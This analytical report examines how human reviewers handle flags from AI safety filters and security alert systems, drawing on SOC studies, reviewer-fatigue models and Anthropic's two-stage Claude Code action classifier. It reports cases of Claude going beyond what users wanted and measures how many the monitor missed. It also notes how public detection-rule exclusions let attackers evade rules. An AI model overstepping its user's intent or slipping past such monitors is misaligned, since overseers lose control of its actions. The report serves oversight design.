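The tester study supports Green's view for cases where people must approve a long series of mostly harmless items, as filter A's reviewers do. But Green's view goes too far as a general claim about human ability. Students in the flight simulator rarely missed events when they had no automated aid, and evidence without a verdict helped the online workers check facts, at least at first. Cigna's doctors presumably had the skill to assess a claim, but the process gave them nothing to assess. Whether people can do the job depends heavily on what they see and how much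 time they have, and a rule that ignores those conditions will permit rubber-stamping.

Green's remedy allows for this. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and then to submit its case for public review. Seeded test items are one way to gather that evidence. If a similar rule had applied to Claude Code, Anthropic would have had to test whether users could spot dangerous commands before relying on them to do so, rather than when it was preparing to replace them as reviewers.

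## What research on security operations centres shows about triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts do much the same job as safety reviewers. Software raises alerts about rare and deliberate harm, most of the alerts are harmless, and a person has to find the ones that aren't. Some people now do both jobs, because Anthropic's Safety Cases go to its customers' security teams. Researchers have interviewed SOC analysts, counted their alerts and run experiments that vary the mix of alerts.

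### Rules, queues and tiers

Many alarms start with a detection rule, a standing query that software runs against every record of activity. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, give the example of a rule that matches whenever someone encodes a file with the Windows program certutil. Attackers can do this to smuggle data out, but the program also has ordinary uses. Such a rule either matches or doesn't, and it gives no score, so a team that wants fewer alarms cannot raise a threshold as it could with a safety filter. The team has to rewrite the rule, delete it or add exceptions.

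A central system collects alerts from many tools, combines related ones and puts the resulting alarms in a queue. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso et al., 2020) describes the usual three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 analysts are the least experienced but make most of the decisions, because they triage the alarms, dismissing harmless ones and escalating possible attacks to Tier 2. Tier 2 analysts, who are more qualified, work out what the attacker did and how to contain it, and Tier 3 deals with threats to the most critical systems.

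Each tier is another chance to miss an attack. If Tier 1 recognises 80% of real attacks and Tier 2 recognises 80% of those it receives, together they catch only 64%. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts how the American retailer Target lost customers' credit card data in 2013 after a failure at the second step. A new $1.6 million detection tool had detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. The researchers say most SOCs avoid automatic responses because false positives are common and a wrong response could disrupt the business.

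### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them British. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99% and said analysts still had to look at them all. But an earlier interview study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

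The disagreement may come from two meanings of "false positive". One is a false alarm, where there was no security event. One interviewee's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The other is a benign trigger, where the rule detects what it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, so a rule that reports vulnerable versions produces many accurate but useless alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%, though they relied on analysts' impressions and did not count alarms.

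The distinction is useful for safety filters too. Suppose a toxicology student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body, and a chemical weapons filter flags the question. The filter has identified the subject correctly, so this is a benign trigger. Flagging a physiology student's question about how nerves carry signals would be a false alarm. Both flags are false positives, but they have different remedies. Better training data could teach the classifier to ignore the physiology question, but no classifier can reliably clear the toxicology question from its text alone, because a poisoner could send the same words. The company needs to know more about the person asking, or decide whether the information is safe to give to anyone.

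Benign triggers also make a filter's precision depend partly on how evaluators define harm. The flag on the toxicology question counts as a false positive unless the evaluator labels the question harmful.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted the causes of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre with a nine-person SOC. The centre's network monitoring software produced 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022.

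| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attacks that failed | 3.95 million | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3.42 million | 23.7% |

Alerts that revealed a new attack were even rarer than the 0.01% suggests, because only three successful attacks produced the 1,114 alerts, and one of them, on a database server, produced 1,101. The researchers also defined benign triggers broadly, including about 2.6 million notices that logging had failed. Without these and other purely informational alerts, the share of benign triggers could be as low as 30%. But the researchers counted only clear cases, and some of the unknown alerts were probably benign triggers too.

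AI companies also need to decide in advance whether reviewers should confirm flags on failed attempts. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses, the conversation has done no damage, but the company may still want to ban the user. Without a rule, reviewers will give inconsistent verdicts.

Analysts usually resolve benign triggers with knowledge that isn't in the alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed analysts who described a suspicious stream of data to a company that the customer had just bought, and a network that suddenly went quiet because its users did not work on Fridays. In a third case, a burst of unusual traffic came from a security tool that coworkers had installed without telling anyone. At NCSA, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a test program that a SOC member had set up and never documented.

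Many organisations hire an outside provider to run their SOC, and its analysts see only the data that the customer agrees to share. Providers also fear looking incompetent or being fined if they miss something. One engineer said this is why they raise many alarms with customers "to be on the safe side". The customer then has to sort out the false positives instead of the provider, much as child-protection bodies do when online platforms over-report.

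### Experiments with different mixes of alarms

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes a web platform for studying how much false positives affect analysts' decisions, which interviews cannot show. People without access to a real SOC can use it to judge simulated alarms. The platform comes with 73 alarms about "impossible travel", which occur when someone logs in to one account from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. Thirty are signs of a possible break-in. The others have innocent explanations, such as a phone that connects through its home country or a virtual private network that makes a user appear to be elsewhere. Many of the harmless alarms are therefore benign triggers, and participants get a guide with the context needed to recognise them.

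The researchers used the platform to compare two levels of false alarms. *Cry Wolf* gives some early results, and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gives the full account. The 2023 paper uses "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, as research on SOCs often does. The participants came from computing courses, mailing lists and the security office at an American university. Each judged 50 alarms, deciding whether to escalate each one to a senior analyst, and received no feedback.

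| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The researchers concluded that analysts become less precise when more alarms are false. The change in the mix of alarms is enough to explain the fall in precision from 80% to 33%, so the fall doesn't show that people judged individual alarms any worse. The averages suggest that the first group wrongly escalated about 28% of false alarms and the second about 23%. If the first group had received the second group's alarms and escalated true and false ones at the same rates as before, it would have escalated about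 five true alarms and 12 false ones, a precision of 31%.

The difference in time is more informative. People took 37% longer to judge each alarm when most were false, even though nobody had told them how reliable the system was. They may have needed to check more carefully, or they may have seen too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. Either way, analysts have more alarms to check and spend longer on each. When half the alarms are false, an analyst must judge 14 to see seven true ones, which takes under four minutes at that group's pace. When 86% are false, the analyst must judge 50, which takes nearly 18 minutes at the slower pace, almost five times as long.

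Detection of true alarms did not differ significantly between the groups. This is only weakly reassuring, because mean detection did fall, and each person in the second group saw only seven true alarms. Participants also worked for less than an hour and could take as long as they liked over each alarm. The 86% level was not extreme, either. The researchers point to an earlier experiment with malicious emails, by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, in which detection fell only when 99% of the items were harmless, about the same share as among filter A's flags.

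SAIBERSOC used a setup closer to a working SOC. Rosso and colleagues divided 124 master's students into 63 small groups, which acted as Tier 1 analysts on a real university system. The researchers secretly inserted two simulated attacks into recorded network traffic, so they knew what each group should find. They borrowed the idea from gravitational-wave observatories, where scientists insert artificial signals to check that their detectors and analysis would pick up a real one.

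All groups saw the same traffic for 50 minutes, but 31 of them worked with 14% of the detection rules switched off. Those rules reported breaches of general policy, such as using chat software, which the university did not forbid. Neither attack triggered any of those rules, so every group received the same evidence of the attacks, but the 31 groups received fewer irrelevant alerts.

| | All rules on | Irrelevant rules off |
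|---|---|---|
| Groups | 32 | 31 |
| Found the easier attack, which raised several urgent alerts | 10 (31%) | 12 (39%) |
| Found the harder attack, which raised one urgent alert | 9 (28%) | 17 (55%) |
| All incidents reported | 73 | 89 |
| Reports about neither attack | 54 | 60 |

Removing irrelevant alerts nearly doubled the share of student groups that found the harder attack. It made no clear difference to how many found the easier one or how well groups reconstructed the attacks they found. The groups with more irrelevant alerts may have missed the harder attack because they ran out of time or overlooked the one alert that mattered. This seems likelier than that they expected every alert to be harmless, because they knew there would be at least one attack.

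Groups with fewer alerts also filed slightly more reports that concerned neither attack, perhaps because they had time to report more of everything. They had little reason to avoid wrong reports, since the researchers credited them for finding an attack and did not penalise mistakes. The experiment included only one harder attack, and a different one might have given a different result. It also did not test the main danger of switching rules off, because no attack depended on the missing rules.

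Students may not behave like working analysts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 SOC employees alarms from their own workplace to triage. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. They may have relied on experience that they could not put into words, or on a general sense of which alarms are usually harmless. Relying on that general sense would be dangerous, because a new attack that resembles a familiar harmless alarm would get through. A banned user also cannot contest a safety reviewer's verdict if it comes without an explanation.

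Evidence on whether AI helps analysts with this work is harder to use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* covers 87 core studies and other work published between 2015 and 2026. It divides the methods into filtering, triage, correlation and "generative augmentation", and reports persistent gaps in the research. In another review, *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025) criticise the field's heavy reliance on proprietary data, which outsiders cannot use to repeat a test. Singh and colleagues' alert-classification tool helped people without security expertise, but working analysts might gain less because they already know their own network.

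### Burnout and the figures that vendors publish

Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alarms as tedious work that can burn analysts out and eventually desensitise them. They also cite earlier fieldwork that traced burnout to management, including how employers assess performance. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards them for dismissing alarms quickly rather than spending an hour on a doubtful one.

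When an experienced analyst leaves, the SOC also loses knowledge of which oddities are normal. A replacement without that knowledge has to investigate them again. Turnover can therefore increase the time each alarm takes and add to the workload of everyone who stays.

High false-alarm levels may not distress people immediately. In the impossible-travel experiment, the two groups gave similar ratings for mental effort and frustration, but the task took less than an hour, so it cannot show the effects of months of such work. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the thesis behind that experiment, suggests that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms because these teach them what normal activity looks like. Roden drew partly on his own experience as an analyst.

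Most figures on burnout and daily alerts come from industry surveys. Security Magazine reports that 62% of respondents to the 2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report said alert fatigue had contributed to turnover, but this figure measures opinions rather than resignations. In the same survey, 79% had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day, though a slow team could cause such a backlog as easily as a tool that raises too many alerts. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* describes a survey in which analysts blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats. Vectra AI, the company behind the survey, works in threat detection and has a commercial interest in dissatisfaction with existing tools.

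A precise figure can have an even weaker basis. According to GreyNoise's *Spoiler Alert*, each analyst wastes 8.4 hours a week on false positives, but GreyNoise acknowledges that it averaged a few existing reports and did no study of its own. It also sells a service for reducing false positives.

Independent figures can be just as alarming, but they vary too much for any of them to be typical. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large organisations received more than 100,000. At NCSA, about 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. Reviewing each day's alerts at five minutes each would have taken about 1,150 hours, or 128 hours for each member of the team. The analysts cannot have examined them all individually, so even an accurate count does not show how much work they did or which alerts they ignored.

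### Rules tuned for quiet

Teams with too many alarms usually narrow the rules that produce them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes complaints that rules cover too few threats, and opposite complaints that they are not specific enough and create unnecessary work. It also cites criticism of machine-learning triage as an "end of pipe" solution, which sorts alerts after poor rules have produced them. Narrowing a rule avoids the extra work, but it also removes alerts before anyone can see whether they mattered.

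Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how this narrowing builds up over time by analysing nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. They looked for exclusions, which tell a rule not to raise an alert in a particular circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

Maintainers were no more likely to remove an exclusion when a mistake would have mattered more. Where a rule was the collection's only cover for an attack technique, 63 of 71 exclusions remained, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 where other rules covered the same technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this may be because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have led someone to reconsider the exclusion. They did not test this directly, but most removals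 came within a year, which is consistent with people removing exclusions only while they still remembered them.

One rule detects programs that load a component for handling backup copies of files. Backup software does this routinely, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's data. Maintainers gradually added 27 exclusions to the rule. In October 2022 they exempted everything in the Program Files folders and asked users, in a note, to replace the exemption with the exact programs they had installed. The exemption was still there three and a half years later. An attacker with the special privileges needed to put a program in those folders can avoid the rule.

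Many exclusions are easier to exploit. Among those based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would apply to any program given the right filename, which takes no special privileges. Because the rules are public, attackers can look up which names to use. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not observe anyone doing so, but they cite research in which other security specialists evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a real company network.

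The exact counts are less certain than the pattern. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 48 of the 58 changes he could classify were new exclusions. A public collection also cannot show what individual SOCs do with their own copies. But the method missed some kinds of narrowing and counted some spelling changes as removals, so exclusions may accumulate faster than the figures suggest.

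An AI company could make the same mistake with the toxicology student. If it exempted prompts that mention coursework, its reviewers would see fewer benign triggers, but anyone can claim to be writing an essay. An exemption for verified university accounts would be harder to abuse. Either exemption could do more hidden damage than a higher threshold, because an ordinary test set is likely to reveal the recall lost by raising the threshold but will miss the gap an exemption creates unless it includes prompts written to exploit that gap. The company could still score exempt conversations and review a small sample, to have some evidence if attackers began to use the exemption.

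### From security alerts to AI flags

SOC research applies most directly to Anthropic's Safety Cases. Other safety reviewers also face rare harm and attackers who adapt, but their work differs enough that only some of the lessons carry over.

Security teams eventually hear about some of the attacks that their software misses. NCSA's network monitoring detected seven of the 11 successful attacks it recorded between 2018 and 2022, and account owners or other sources revealed the other four. This gives a rough upper limit on the software's recall, since nobody can count attacks that went unnoticed. AI companies often lack even this information. If someone uses a chatbot's answer to plan a poisoning, the victim's family and the police may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Seeded test items, like the simulated attacks in SAIBERSOC, are therefore even more useful for safety filters than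 for SOCs.

Reviewers at an AI company also have less context than analysts in an in-house SOC. An analyst can ask a colleague why a server is behaving oddly, but a safety reviewer cannot phone the toxicology student's supervisor. Privacy rules may keep the reviewer from seeing earlier conversations that would clear the student. When the user is an employee, their company's security team can find out what they were working on, but people who use a chatbot at home have no such team.

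Burnout among security analysts comes mainly from tedium and pressure, since network logs seldom upset anyone. People who review suspected child abuse or suicidal conversations face the same repetition and also have to read distressing material, so turnover in SOCs may be a poor guide to turnover among these reviewers. Reading more of a case can improve their verdict, but it also exposes them to more of that material.

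The value of a late review depends on how much harm it can still prevent. In the attack on NCSA's database server, the intruder got in at 03:42, the first alert came two minutes later, and an analyst cut the server off at 07:11. By then the intruder had used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords, but cutting it off stopped the attack. Likewise, a late review can stop a chatbot user who needs weeks of further help, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

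## Whether flagging more can make a system catch less

Removing irrelevant alerts helped the student groups in the SAIBERSOC experiment, but neither attack depended on the missing alerts. A company that raises its safety filter's threshold usually loses some harmful items along with the false positives. The whole system then catches more only if reviewers do well enough on the shorter queue to make up for the loss. The same reasoning gives an argument against very high recall:

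1. A flag has an effect only if a reviewer confirms it.
2. Higher recall brings more flags.
3. Reviewers have a fixed amount of time.
4. Reviewers recognise a smaller share of harmful items as their load rises.
5. Therefore, past some point, higher recall lowers the end-to-end catch rate.

The fifth statement follows from the first four only if reviewers' detection rate falls fast enough as their load grows. If a heavier load made reviewers only slightly worse, the extra recall could still outweigh the loss.

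### The turning point

Let *r* be the filter's recall and *H*(*r*) the reviewer detection rate at the load which that recall produces. The end-to-end catch rate is

*C*(*r*) = *r* × *H*(*r*).

Its slope is *H*(*r*) + *r* × *H′*(*r*), where *H′*(*r*) is the slope of the detection rate and is negative if detection falls. The catch rate stops rising when this sum reaches zero, which happens when

1 / *r* = −*H′*(*r*) / *H*(*r*).

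For a small change in the threshold, the left side is the proportional gain in recall and the right side is the proportional loss in detection, each per unit of recall. Lowering the threshold helps while the gain is larger, but once the loss is larger, the system catches less.

Moving from filter A to filter B raises recall from 95% to 99%, a proportional gain of 4.2%. If the company keeps its 112 reviewers, the time they have for each flag falls from four minutes to about 48 seconds. Suppose they recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they review at four minutes each. With filter A, the system then catches 76 of the 100 harmful conversations each day. Filter B does better only if reviewers still recognise more than 76.8% at 48 seconds. Whatever their original detection rate, they would have to keep about 96% of it for filter B to match filter A.

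The margin is small because recall was already high. A filter with 95% recall can improve by at most 5.3%, however many flags it adds. A filter that goes from 50% to 75% recall improves by 50%, and the system would still catch more as long as reviewers' detection rate fell by less than a third. The argument therefore applies mainly to filters that already catch nearly everything.

The number of harmful items reviewers would miss at 48 seconds depends on how they use the time. In the earlier model, *d′* grows with the square root of the amount read. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful items and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless ones at four minutes, they would recognise only about 30% of harmful items at 48 seconds with the same rate of wrong confirmations. The system would then catch about 30 harmful conversations a day instead of 76.

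But reviewers don't have to give every flag the same amount of time. If they could dismiss 90% of filter B's flags in 20 seconds each, they would have about five minutes for each of the others. Filter B would then beat filter A as long as the quick look discarded fewer than four of the 99 harmful conversations. Erbacher found no study showing that security analysts can work this way.

### Models of a reviewer who tires

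The idea that an alarm's best threshold depends on the person who checks it is at least four decades old. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) modelled an automatic alarm and its operator, as in a cockpit or a power station's control room. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. The paper showed that this threshold was not the best for the alarm and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload could greatly improve their combined performance.

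Later work on "learning to defer" trains a system to decide which cases an AI should handle and which should go to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system for fraud detection, called DeCCaF. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly, then assigns cases to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's daily limit. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4%. The analysts' accuracy did not change with load, so extra alerts could exceed what the team had time for but could not make anyone's judgement worse.

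*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) adds that decline in accuracy. In its system, FALCON, a simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then becomes less accurate with each case handled. FALCON counts the cases and gives the AI more of the work as the person tires. On four sets of images, it beat earlier methods by about one to three points on a 100-point accuracy score. Sharing the work helped little when the simulated people hardly tired.

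Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions against an older study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That is a relative drop of 15%, nearly four times the drop that filter B's extra recall could offset.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied these ideas to the approval of AI agents' actions. Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. Many of the 125 were deliberately ambiguous or disguised. A guard gave each action a risk score, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalated everything above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each review after that lowered the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

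| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the result shows only what would happen if reviewers tired this way. Turan acknowledges this and credits FALCON and DeCCaF with the underlying ideas. The simulation is still useful because it shows how much the advice on escalation depends on the reviewer. In a separate calculation that ignored reviewer fatigue and treated misses as much worse than false alarms, the policy with the lowest expected loss was to escalate almost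 everything.

The percentages would not carry over to a real service. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so the guard had to escalate a large share of all actions to catch the dangerous ones. Where harm is rare, the best share to escalate would probably be much smaller. The formula also leaves out recovery during breaks, which exaggerates fatigue. But it starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's paid testers did worse than Turan's exhausted reviewer even early in a session.

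Turan also measured how much three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers, agreed about which actions are risky. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. If human reviewers differ as much, a company's measured detection rate will depend heavily on who labeled the actions.

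### Flags that work without a reviewer

The argument fails when a filter blocks automatically. Filter B would stop 99 harmful conversations a day and filter A 95, however tired the reviewers were. The same is true when a flag transfers the user to a weaker model, provided that model can't give the harmful help. In both cases the filter with higher recall catches more, but it also interrupts about 40,000 more harmless conversations each day.

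A flag that nobody confirms can still be useful later if the company keeps a record of it. Investigators can search old flags after an incident, and a reviewer who recognises one harmful conversation can look back through the rest of the account. This matters most for misuse that takes many attempts. Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful answers, each from a separate flagged conversation, and hurried reviewers recognise 30% of such conversations. If the reviews are independent, the reviewers have about a 97% chance of recognising at least one.

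A disguise that fools one reviewer may fool the next, so real reviews are not independent. The attacker may also have most of the answers before anyone notices. A record helps even less against harm that needs only one success, such as a single answer that helps someone poison a relative. For such harm, the right measure is the catch rate for individual conversations.

The second step, that higher recall brings more flags, holds only if the classifier stays the same. A company that switches to a better one, such as OpenAI's new image classifier, could lower the threshold somewhat and still send its reviewers less work than before.

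### More reviewers and shorter queues

A company can change how much reviewer time it has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing down is practical when the company runs the agents itself, but much less so when members of the public are waiting for answers.

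With 557 reviewers instead of 112, filter B's flags would again get four minutes each. But only one in 506 would be harmful, compared with one in 106 for filter A, and rarity can lower detection even when reviewers have enough time. A drop in detection from 80% to 76% would cancel the benefit of filter B's higher recall, even with the 445 additional reviewers.

A company that can't hire more reviewers could leave some flags unread, but choosing them at random works badly. Spending four minutes on each flag, 112 reviewers could judge about a fifth of filter B's flags. Those would contain about 20 of the 99 harmful conversations, and the reviewers would recognise 16. Skimming every flag would catch more, even at the 30% detection rate from the square-root model.

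A much more serious objection to the argument is that reviewers can work through the queue in order of score. Filter B is the same classifier as filter A at a lower threshold, so its highest-scoring 10,094 flags are exactly the ones filter A would have produced. If reviewers start at the top, take four minutes over each flag and are free to ignore the rest, they will catch about as many harmful conversations as with filter A, however many extra flags there are. In one comparison described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), targeted escalation caught about 15% more misbehaviour than blanket oversight.

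This defence works only if the scores rank the flags usefully, so it fails when a monitor gives many harmless runs its top score. It also fails if the company requires a verdict on every flag or judges reviewers by how many they close.

### How far detection really falls

A reviewer's load can rise through longer sessions or less time per item. Most evidence that long sessions do damage comes from experiments, but a very large study of real work points the other way. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists who examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, close to the proportion of harmful items among filter A's flags.

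The specialists' cancer detection did not decline over runs of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. In part of the study, two specialists examined the same batch in opposite orders. Both became faster and called back fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end can't explain the change.

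These specialists chose their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, which a fixed team facing five times as many flags could not do. Their time per case fell by a quarter, whereas filter B would cut it by four-fifths. In a similar Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, the rate of detected cancers did fall, by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false positives fell by 19%. A 5% loss would slightly outweigh filter B's gain in recall. The English specialists may have called back so many women at first that when they became stricter, they dropped only those with the faintest signs.

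A hurried reviewer may dismiss a flag, much as a patent examiner who has no time to find grounds for refusal may let an application through. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) describes an analysis of 1.4 million American patent applications by the researchers Frakes and Wasserman. Examiners in higher pay grades, who get fewer hours per application, granted more patents. The researchers estimated that doubling the time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. But the grant rate doesn't show how many of the additional patents were mistakes.

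The link between time and detection looks much weaker in *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of bowel scans. Radiologists who spent 16% longer on scans they judged normal had a detection rate for polyps that was about 1% higher. Extending that line to an 80% cut in time would imply a loss of about 5%, which is again just enough to make filter B worse. This is a rough guide at best, since it goes far beyond the data and compares different radiologists rather than the same ones in a hurry. Many studies of reading speed also involve few radiologists and few scans, according to a review covered in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*

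With a smaller change of threshold, whether the system catches more or less can depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose a company raises recall from 95% to 96%, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. The 112 reviewers would have about 3.6 minutes for each flag. If detection followed the line from the bowel scans, it would fall by about 0.6%, less than the 1% gain in recall, so the system would catch slightly more. In the square-root model, detection would fall from 80% to about 77%, and the system would catch 74 harmful conversations a day instead of 76.

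No published study has measured this curve for people who review AI safety flags, so a company can't look up its own turning point. It could estimate one by randomly varying the number of flags per shift and comparing how many seeded test items reviewers recognise at each level.

### Queues, prompts and outside bodies

With automatic blocks and transfers excluded, the argument still applies to review queues, approval prompts and reports to outside bodies.

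Flagging more can make a developer's own system catch less if the company acts only on confirmed flags, keeps its staff fixed and makes them judge every flag. The developer can change any of those conditions, so a drop in catches after the threshold falls is avoidable and reflects bad management. Customers who receive Anthropic's Safety Cases have fewer options, because they control the staffing but not the detection.

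Approval prompts fit the argument more closely. A coding agent stops at each prompt and waits, so the user can't review the riskiest commands first, and no second reviewer can share the work. In Anthropic's tester study, detection fell from 17% to 5%, a proportional loss of about 70%. If the number of prompts caused all of that loss, even raising recall from 95% to 100% could not make up for it. The true effect of the prompts may be smaller, but any proportional loss above 5% would still outweigh that increase in recall.

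Flagging more can harm outside bodies that receive the reports, even if no reviewer tires. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that must report suspected money laundering to the government. A bank has some idea of how suspicious each transfer is, but a short report can't convey it all, so in the model the government sees only whether a report exists. The government fines banks for failing to report a transfer that turns out to be criminal, but never for reporting an innocent one. If the fines are high enough, banks report everything, and investigators know no more about where to look than if the banks had reported nothing.

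Takáts found that American records fitted the model. Over the previous decade, fines and reports had risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen and estimates of the amount laundered had stayed stable. But prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible because, in Takáts's model, moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive fines harm it.

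American platforms that report child abuse material face similar incentives. According to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*, an agent in New Mexico testified that tips from Meta to his department doubled between 2024 and 2025. Many lacked essential images or text, or did not describe a crime. Officers suspected that Meta was letting its AI flag too much to avoid penalties, after a 2024 law expanded what platforms must report. Writing in Lawfare, members of the Stanford team behind the CyberTipline study say people across the political spectrum believe the volume of reports leads to missed chances to rescue children, though nobody has measured how many.

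The million false reports from Amazon don't settle the matter either, because they failed for lack of information, not because officers were too tired to recognise the real cases. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that senders pay for some of the harm they do by diluting everyone else's reports. A platform that had to pay for each false positive it passed on would have a reason to check its flags first.

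## Ways to cut the load and what each gives up

A company can keep a high-recall filter and still send its reviewers fewer flags by having a second, more accurate classifier check the flags first. Reviewers then read only what both classifiers flag as harmful.

### Two classifiers in a row

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, filters actions in two stages, although no person reviews the actions it blocks. The first stage passes or flags each action without reasoning, under instructions to flag when in doubt. The second stage reasons step by step about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it.

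Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real oversteps missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

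The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but misses rise in both tests. A second stage cannot reduce misses because it checks only what the first stage flagged, so it can clear flags but not add them. If the first stage has recall *r*₁ and the second keeps a share *k* of the harmful items the first flagged, their combined recall is *r*₁ × *k*, which cannot exceed *r*₁. Here it is 93.4% × 89%, or 83%.

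The trade-off still favors reviewers, because the second stage keeps 89% of harmful flags and less than 5% of harmless ones, which raises the ratio of harmful to harmless flags about nineteenfold. Anthropic could have reduced false positives to the same 0.4% by making the first stage stricter, but a classifier that doesn't reason would probably have missed more harmful content.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from cases that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, which leaves out any overstep that nobody noticed.

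Suppose filter B, the invented filter with 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, had a second stage as good as Claude Code's. Reviewers would receive about 2,440 flags a day instead of 50,094, and one in 28 would be harmful instead of one in 506. At four minutes a flag, 27 people could review them. But only 88 of the 100 harmful conversations would reach reviewers, compared with 95 from filter A. If reviewers recognised 80% of those, they would catch 70 a day, compared with 76 with filter A. A company that kept filter A's 112 reviewers could give each flag more than 16 minutes. To match filter A, they would need to recognise 86% of the harmful conversations that reach them, which seems achievable with four times as long per flag.

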